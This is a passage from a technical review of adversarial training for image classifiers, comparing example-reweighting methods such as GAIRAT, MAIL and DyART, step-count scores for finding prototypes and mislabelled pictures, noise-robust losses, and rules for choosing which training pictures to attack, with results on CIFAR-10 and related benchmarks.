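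Despite its name, local reweighting also shifts weight between pictures. If $p_y$ is 0.1 on a picture's PGD variant and the margin is −0.6 on its Carlini-Wagner variant, the two variants' weights add up to 4.4. For a safe picture with a $p_y$ of 0.9 and a margin of 0.85, they add up to 1.4. This threefold difference is far smaller than GAIRAT's.

The minimum of 0.1 should rarely take effect, because it applies only when the network gives the true class a probability above 99.9% on both variants. Salvatore and colleagues report that robust networks typically have a confidence of 60 to 70% even on natural test pictures they classify correctly. Yet adding the minimum raised AutoAttack accuracy from 47.80% to 48.60% in Gao and colleagues' tests, so their code may scale the weights down before applying the minimum.

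On ResNet-18, local reweighting raised accuracy by 1.9 points under PGD and 0.8 points under the Carlini-Wagner attack, but AutoAttack accuracy was nearly the same as with ordinary training (48.60% against 48.57%). There was also no real difference under AutoAttack with WRN-32-10 or a TRADES version. The method avoids the damage GAIRAT's weights do, but it requires two attacks per picture and gives no measurable gain against attacks outside its training.

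### How fast the boundary moves

Xu and colleagues asked whether training actually moves the boundary away from vulnerable pictures. They define the boundary's speed for a picture as the rate at which its boundary distance changes during training. If $\hat{x}$ is the nearest boundary point and $\varphi$ is the logit margin, then in the $\ell_\infty$ norm the speed is

$$s = \frac{\nabla_\theta \varphi(\hat{x}) \cdot \dot{\theta}}{\|\nabla_x \varphi(\hat{x})\|_1}$$

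where $\dot{\theta}$ is the rate of change of the network's parameters. The numerator says how fast the logit margin at that boundary point is rising. The denominator is the slope of the logit margin, which converts this into a distance in pixel values. If an update raises the margin at $\hat{x}$ by 0.1 and the slope is 50, the boundary moves away by 0.002, or about 0.5/255.

The researchers tested how ordinary adversarial training moves the decision boundary in two partly trained networks, one of which had already had some adversarial training. They ran a single update on a batch and used FAB to find the nearest boundary points. Among the pictures within 8/255 of the boundary, 28.8% in one network and 29.4% in the other ended up closer to it, even though the update was computed from those pictures. Putting extra weight on one vulnerable picture can therefore push the boundary towards another.

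Their method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), uses an estimate of the distance $R$ directly in the loss. It adds a robustness term to the ordinary loss on natural examples:

$$h(R) = \frac{1}{a} e^{-aR} \quad \text{if } R < r_0, \qquad h(R) = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Finding the nearest boundary point exactly would take too much computation, because FAB has to handle every rival class separately. DyART instead replaces the highest rival logit with a smooth combination of all rival logits. This produces a "soft" boundary slightly closer to the picture than the real one, and makes each of the 20 search steps per picture about as fast as a PGD step. Pictures on the wrong side of the soft boundary contribute only their natural loss.

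Xu and colleagues chose an exponential to prioritize smaller distances, but their CIFAR-10 settings do so only slightly. With $a = 3$ and $r_0 = 16/255$, the weight on a picture falls only from 1 at the boundary to 0.83 at the cutoff. The robustness term therefore treats all correctly classified pictures within 16/255 of the boundary almost equally and ignores the rest.

Even so, DyART moved the boundary in the wrong direction less often. In the network without earlier adversarial training, the boundary moved closer to 15.3% of the pictures within 4/255 of it, down from 29.2%. On WRN-28-10, DyART's AutoAttack accuracy after full training was 54.69%, compared with 53.20% for ordinary adversarial training and 54.28% for TRADES. DyART was also 2.6 points more accurate than TRADES on natural pictures, although TRADES was more robust at budgets of 12/255 and 16/255.

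### Where the larger gains come from

Better scores and losses have added at most one or two points to ordinary adversarial training, apart from a few results on SVHN. Extra training images and regularisation have added more. The table compares changes in AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row comes from experiments by Xu and colleagues, and the other rows come from experiments by Kanai and colleagues. Adversarial weight perturbation, a regularisation method, trains the network to keep its loss low when its parameters change slightly.

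| Change | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AT to SOVR, WRN-34-10 | 51.9% | 53.1% | 1.2 |
| Weight perturbation added to ordinary AT, WRN-34-10 | 51.9% | 55.0% | 3.1 |
| SOVR added to weight perturbation, WRN-34-10 | 55.0% | 56.0% | 1.0 |
| SOVR added to a million generated images, WRN-28-10 | 59.3% | 60.9% | 1.6 |
| Generated images added to DyART, WRN-28-10 | 54.7% | 63.9% | 9.2 |

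SOVR still helps when added to other methods, but its gain is small compared with the effect of generated images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard scores 75.28%, about 19 points above the best result Kanai and colleagues obtained without extra images.

Newer methods tend to use example weights as one part of a larger design. Liu, Yang and colleagues get much of their improvement from parameter interpolation. After each epoch, they mix the new parameters with those from the previous epoch, and the old parameters count for more as training goes on. They also add a penalty that keeps the logits on a natural example and its adversarial version in similar proportions. This penalty includes the factor $1 - p_y(x)$ from MART, so it also mildly reweights the examples. The full method reached 48.80% accuracy under AutoAttack on ResNet-18, compared with 46.33% for ordinary adversarial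 training.

Their experiments also contain the strongest evidence for MAIL. On WRN-32-10, interpolation raised MAIL's AutoAttack accuracy from 47.26% to 52.22% and that of ordinary adversarial training from 47.78% to only 48.35%, which put MAIL 3.9 points ahead. Interpolation may average out some of the noise that unequal weights add to the updates. TRADES with interpolation and no example weights still did better than MAIL, at 53.73%.

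Entropy-based weights are still used in adversarial distillation, where a small network learns from the predictions of a larger robust one. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports that a ResNet-18 reached 50.35% accuracy under AutoAttack when the weights came from entropy on variants, and 47.85% when they came from entropy on natural examples. The variant-based weights also improved three earlier distillation methods. The choice of score can therefore change accuracy by a few points even when the larger network already supplies much of the robustness.

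Some recent methods no longer prioritize the most vulnerable examples. In *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024) add a term that widens the gaps between the true class's probability and the others. They apply it only to variants that the network still classifies correctly after a PGD attack, to which GAIRAT gives almost no weight. They exclude misclassified variants because the term could lower the true class's probability further. They report better robustness under AutoAttack and Carlini-Wagner attacks.

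Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, adjust the attack by class when some classes have far fewer training pictures than others. They give rare classes a larger perturbation budget and common classes a smaller one. This method moves the boundary away from the rare classes without estimating how close each picture is to it.

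## Using the count to sort training data and save computation

Step counts can also sort the training pictures, and researchers used them this way before GAIRAT. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) looked for the pictures that best show what a network has learned about a class. They ran up to ten steps of iterated FGSM, an attack close to PGD, on ImageNet photographs. They called a picture a prototype if the network still classified it correctly after ten steps, and a criticism if the network's prediction changed after one.

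### Typical and unusual pictures

To test the selection, Stock and Cisse showed people six pictures from each of six classes and asked them to assign a new picture to the right class. People succeeded 57.06% of the time when each class's pictures were three prototypes and three criticisms chosen by step count, 50.64% when the pictures were chosen by MMD-critic, an existing statistical method, and 49.80% when they were chosen at random. The experiment had about 1,600 valid answers across seven conditions, so each figure has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. The step count's lead over MMD-critic is only 1.4 times the standard error of the difference and could easily be due to chance.

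In the basketball class, about 53% of the training pictures showed at least one Black person and 55% at least one white person. Pictures with at least one Black person made up 78% of the prototypes that Stock and Cisse inspected and about 20% of the criticisms, while those with at least one white person made up 44% of the prototypes and about 90% of the criticisms. The network had apparently learned to associate basketball with Black players, so correctly labelled pictures of white players tended to have low counts.

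Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, took up the idea but replaced the count with the size of the smallest change that an attack could find. They describe this as generally more accurate and 10 to 100 times slower. They compared it with four other scores of how typical a picture is:

- how little a network's prediction changes after further training on other data
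- how well several different networks agree on the picture
- how confident those networks are on average
- how much privacy protection training can have before the network fails to learn the picture. (This kind of training adds noise so that no single example has much influence.)

The five scores were strongly correlated overall. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the size of the smallest change correlated most closely with stability under further training, and on ImageNet with agreement and confidence. One exception was the digit 1 in MNIST, which networks were very confident about even though small changes were enough to flip its label.

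Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured how early a network settles on its answer. After each layer, they classified a picture by a vote among the 30 training pictures with the most similar internal representations. The prediction depth is the first layer from which the vote always matches the network's final answer. For CIFAR-10 test pictures, averaged over 25 networks, prediction depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the gap between the two highest logits and −0.69 with boundary distance, estimated as that gap divided by the size of its gradient. Correlations of this size mean that either measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other.

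Neither comparison includes the step count, so these correlations support its use only indirectly. They also come mainly from networks without adversarial training, for which counts at the usual step size are not very informative. Durgule's ordinary network, for example, mostly failed after a single attack step. In Stock and Cisse's robustness test, ten steps of size 0.001, about an eighth of the usual size, still reduced accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%.

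### Low counts as a sign of wrong labels

A picture of a truck labeled "cat" should be very easy to attack, because the network may classify it as a truck before the attack starts. In *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that if one PGD step is enough to attack a picture, its label is probably wrong, and they propose using this to detect wrong labels.

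The argument depends on adversarial training. With ordinary training, a network can memorise a wrong label by creating a small island of the wrong class around the picture. Adversarial training also fits variants of nearby, correctly labelled pictures, which tends to remove the island. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with 23 points in a square, two of them mislabelled. Ordinary training produced an island around each mislabelled point. With adversarial training, the islands shrank as the number of PGD steps increased and disappeared at four steps.

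The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and MNIST with 10% to 40% of the training labels changed, either to a random other class (symmetric noise) or to an adjacent class (pair-flipping noise). After 100 epochs of ordinary training, a ResNet-18 fitted the wrong CIFAR-10 labels as well as the right ones, but with adversarial training it remained much less accurate on the wrong labels.

Zhu and colleagues then plotted the distributions of the step count and the loss for correctly and incorrectly labelled pictures. The step count separated the two groups better than the loss, most clearly with 40% pair-flipping noise, where the losses of the two groups overlapped. Zhu and colleagues give no precision or recall, so it is hard to tell how many labels a given cutoff would misclassify.

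The advantage under pair-flipping noise may come more from the network's prediction than from the number of steps. Suppose 40% of cat pictures have the label "dog", and the network learns this ratio and gives a typical cat picture probabilities of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". The loss is 0.51 if the label is "cat" and 0.92 if it is "dog", a gap that normal differences in confidence could hide. But the network predicts "cat" in both cases, so every such picture with the label "dog" has a count of 0. Comparing the prediction with the label would separate the two groups just as well, without an attack.

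### Correcting labels during training

Zhu and colleagues use the count to train what they call a robust annotator, a network that labels new pictures even if someone has attacked them. Its training works as follows:

1. For the first 40 epochs, the network has ordinary adversarial training with the given labels.
2. After that, the algorithm computes the step count of every picture in a batch of 128, and its loss on the natural picture.
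3. It selects the pictures that have a count below 2 and a loss in the top 20% of the batch.
4. It replaces their labels with the network's own predictions and continues adversarial training.

The test used CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric label noise. When all the new pictures had been attacked, the annotator labelled them more accurately than a network trained on the same noisy labels without relabelling. An ordinary network was more accurate when no pictures were attacked, but its accuracy dropped sharply once more than about 20% of them were.

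The step count has very little effect in this procedure. A count of 1 normally means that the network predicts the given label before the attack, so step 4 leaves the label unchanged. Generally, only pictures that the network already misclassifies get a new label, though a random start can create exceptions. The loss cutoff also equals the noise rate, which someone with a real dataset would not know.

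Wrong labels also harm adversarially trained networks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Nrat*, trained three kinds of adversarially robust network on CIFAR-10 with added label noise. Accuracy on both natural and attacked pictures fell considerably as the noise increased. Accuracy on natural pictures also began to decline partway through training, whereas Zhu and colleagues had seen no obvious overfitting of this kind.

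### Should low counts get more weight or new labels?

GAIRAT gives its largest weights to the same pictures that Zhu and colleagues suspect of having wrong labels. Everyone who wrote *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* also worked on the paper by Zhu and colleagues, but the two papers make different assumptions. GAIRAT sets outliers aside and treats the labels as correct, while the later experiments by Zhu and colleagues deliberately add wrong ones.

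The better treatment depends on how many labels are wrong. Suppose a network misclassifies 16.25% of the correctly labelled pictures in a training set of 1,000, which is the error rate of the ResNet-18 in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* on natural test pictures. Suppose it also disagrees with 90% of the wrong labels, and that every picture whose label it disagrees with has a count of 0.

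| | 1% of labels wrong | 20% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, count of 0 | 9 | 180 |
| Correct label, count of 0 | 161 | 130 |
| Share of zero counts with a wrong label | 5% | 58% |

With 1% of labels wrong, a count of 0 is poor evidence against a label. Relabelling all 170 of these pictures would correct at most nine labels and spoil 161. With 20% wrong, relabelling all 310 would correct up to 180 and spoil 130. Zhu and colleagues' loss condition limits the damage by allowing at most 200 of those 310 labels to change. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that 8% to 38.5% of labels are wrong in real-world datasets, which would put many of them closer to 20% than to 1%.

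Low-count pictures may not deserve more weight, even if most of them have correct labels. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* tested the opposite approach, co-teaching, on CIFAR-10 with its original labels. Co-teaching trains two networks together, and each picks low-loss pictures for the other, so high-loss pictures tend to drop out. The paper compared this with temporal ensembling, which keeps every picture but penalises predictions that differ from a running average of earlier ones. The penalty prevents the network from becoming very confident about hard pictures late in training.

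| Method | Natural | PGD-10 | AutoAttack, best version | AutoAttack, last version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 83.75% | 52.64% | 47.74% | 41.84% |
| Co-teaching | 81.94% | 51.27% | 49.60% | 48.49% |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.35% | 55.79% | 50.59% | 49.62% |

Co-teaching did slightly worse than ordinary training under PGD and better under AutoAttack, while GAIRAT showed the reverse pattern. The paper attributes co-teaching's weaker results compared with temporal ensembling to the loss of training data. These results suggest that filtering out hard pictures works better than emphasising them, and that keeping them without forcing the network to be certain works better still.

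### Telling a hard picture from a mislabelled one

A count of 0 doesn't show whether a picture is mislabelled or is correctly labelled but hard for the network to classify. Baldock and colleagues distinguished these cases better by measuring each picture's prediction depth both when it was in the training set and when it was not. They trained 250 networks on random 90% samples of the data, so every picture was left out of some samples.

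| Depth when left out | Depth when trained on | Typical pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Clear examples of their class |
| Low | High | Mislabelled pictures, and pictures that look like another class |
| High | Low | Pictures that resemble two classes but are easy to place once the label is known |
| High | High | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of object |

A network that was not trained on a mislabelled picture settles early on a class other than the label, but it usually settles late on an ambiguous picture. Step counts could also help tell the two apart if a second attack used the network's own prediction as the label. Suppose a clear photograph of a truck is labelled "cat". Its count is 0 for "cat" but might be 10 for "truck". A blurry cat that the network classifies as a dog would have a low count for both "cat" and "dog". The network must not have memorised the given label,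 so it would be safest to train it without the picture.

This test would still fail for some correctly labelled pictures. Baldock and colleagues found that birds in flight against a blue sky look like airplanes to the network. Such a bird could have a count of 0 for "bird" and a high count for "airplane", just like an airplane mislabelled as a bird, so somebody would have to look at the picture to tell which it is.

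Combining scores can also help sort training data. Carlini and colleagues looked for pictures that several networks classified confidently but that were close to the boundary and hard to learn with privacy protection. These "memorized exceptions" included mislabelled and ambiguous pictures. They made up about 10% of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST pictures with the smallest boundary distances, so most pictures near the boundary are probably not labelling errors. Pictures that scored badly only under privacy protection tended to belong to rare but valid groups. They included every handwritten 1 with serifs in the MNIST training set.

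Another signal of a wrong label is how the probability of the given label changes during training. *Learning from Training Dynamics* (2022) adds wrong labels to a fairly clean dataset, records these probabilities, and trains a small network to recognise the patterns that wrong labels produce. That network can then check other datasets. Its accuracy presumably depends on how closely the artificial errors resemble real ones.

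Methods that rely on the loss alone have the same weakness as the step count. *Step-E* (2025) gradually drops high-loss examples during training and improves accuracy on datasets with human labelling errors. But according to the paper, this filter may also remove rare patterns and miss errors that are easy to learn.

Chen and colleagues avoid having to judge individual labels by changing the loss function. They use losses that add up to a constant $C$ over all possible labels, whatever the network predicts. If $L_y$ is the loss for the correct label, there are ten classes, and symmetric noise changes a share η of the labels, the average loss is

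$$(1-\eta)L_y + \frac{\eta}{9}(C - L_y) = \left(1 - \frac{10\eta}{9}\right)L_y + \frac{\eta C}{9}$$

As long as η is below 0.9, the noise only rescales the loss and adds a constant, so the best network is the same as with correct labels. Cross-entropy does not have this property. The guarantee may fail for adversarial variants if the wrong labels mostly come from similar classes, such as "car" for "truck".

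### Attacking only some of the pictures

If many pictures are already robust, adversarial training could save time by attacking only the vulnerable ones. The step count can't identify these in advance, because computing it requires running the attack.

*Adversarial training with informed data selection* (Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues, 2023) shows that selecting pictures after the attack saves little time. The researchers generated a variant of every picture with 20 PGD steps, then updated the network using only the half of each batch with the highest losses, natural pictures included. Robust accuracy stayed about the same, but total training time fell by only 2%, from 20,200 to 19,771 seconds. Early-stopped PGD shortens the attack itself, but not for guarded pictures.

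Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, choose the pictures first. One of their two rules uses the logit margin $m$ on the natural picture, which takes a single forward pass. The chance of selecting a picture is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{|m| + c}$$

where $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A picture with a margin of 0.5 is therefore about ten times as likely to come up in a draw as one with a margin of 5. Because the formula uses the absolute value, a margin of −5 counts the same as 5. The rule thus rarely attacks pictures that the network confidently gets wrong, many of which may be mislabelled. The step count would be 0 for all of these, just as for a picture barely on the wrong side of the boundary.

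The second rule compares each picture's loss gradient, taken with respect to the network's parameters, with the average gradient of the batch. It favours pictures whose gradients point in a similar direction and never selects one whose gradient points the opposite way.

Both rules attack 25% of each batch. The selection is random for the first two epochs because early margins are unreliable. The training loss is the average loss over the attacked pictures plus a weighted average over all the natural pictures, so the unselected ones still contribute. Ye and colleagues tested a small network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

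| Training | MNIST, natural | MNIST, PGD-40 | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 98.98% | 0.00% | 89.27% | 11.55% |
| All pictures attacked | 97.78% | 91.14% | 78.73% | 38.02% |
| Random 25% | 97.37% | 88.98% | 71.28% | 30.23% |
| 25% by margin | 98.11% | 91.25% | 79.32% | 40.25% |
| 25% by gradient | 98.26% | 90.77% | 73.48% | 32.19% |

Selecting which pictures to attack by their margin matched or slightly beat attacking every picture. On CIFAR-10, it gave ten percentage points more robustness than random selection, while the gradient rule gave only about two points more.

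Attacking only a quarter of the pictures removes three quarters of the attack's gradient computations, but the saving in training time was smaller. On CIFAR-10, training time fell by 22%, from 255.62 to 198.53 minutes, although Ye and colleagues describe this as "nearly a 2×" reduction.

The CIFAR-10 baselines also look weak. The ResNet-18 reached 38.02% accuracy under PGD-40 when every picture was attacked, while Gonçalves and colleagues reported 47.51% for the same architecture under the longer PGD-100. Random selection lowered accuracy on natural pictures by seven points compared with attacking every picture, although fewer attacks would normally raise it. Better-tuned training might change the ranking.

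Ye and colleagues list AutoAttack among their tests but report results only for PGD. As with GAIRAT and MAIL, the method's lead under PGD may not hold under AutoAttack, because the method selects pictures by margin and seldom attacks those with large margins. The loss on natural pictures still includes them, but it does not train the network to resist attacks on them.
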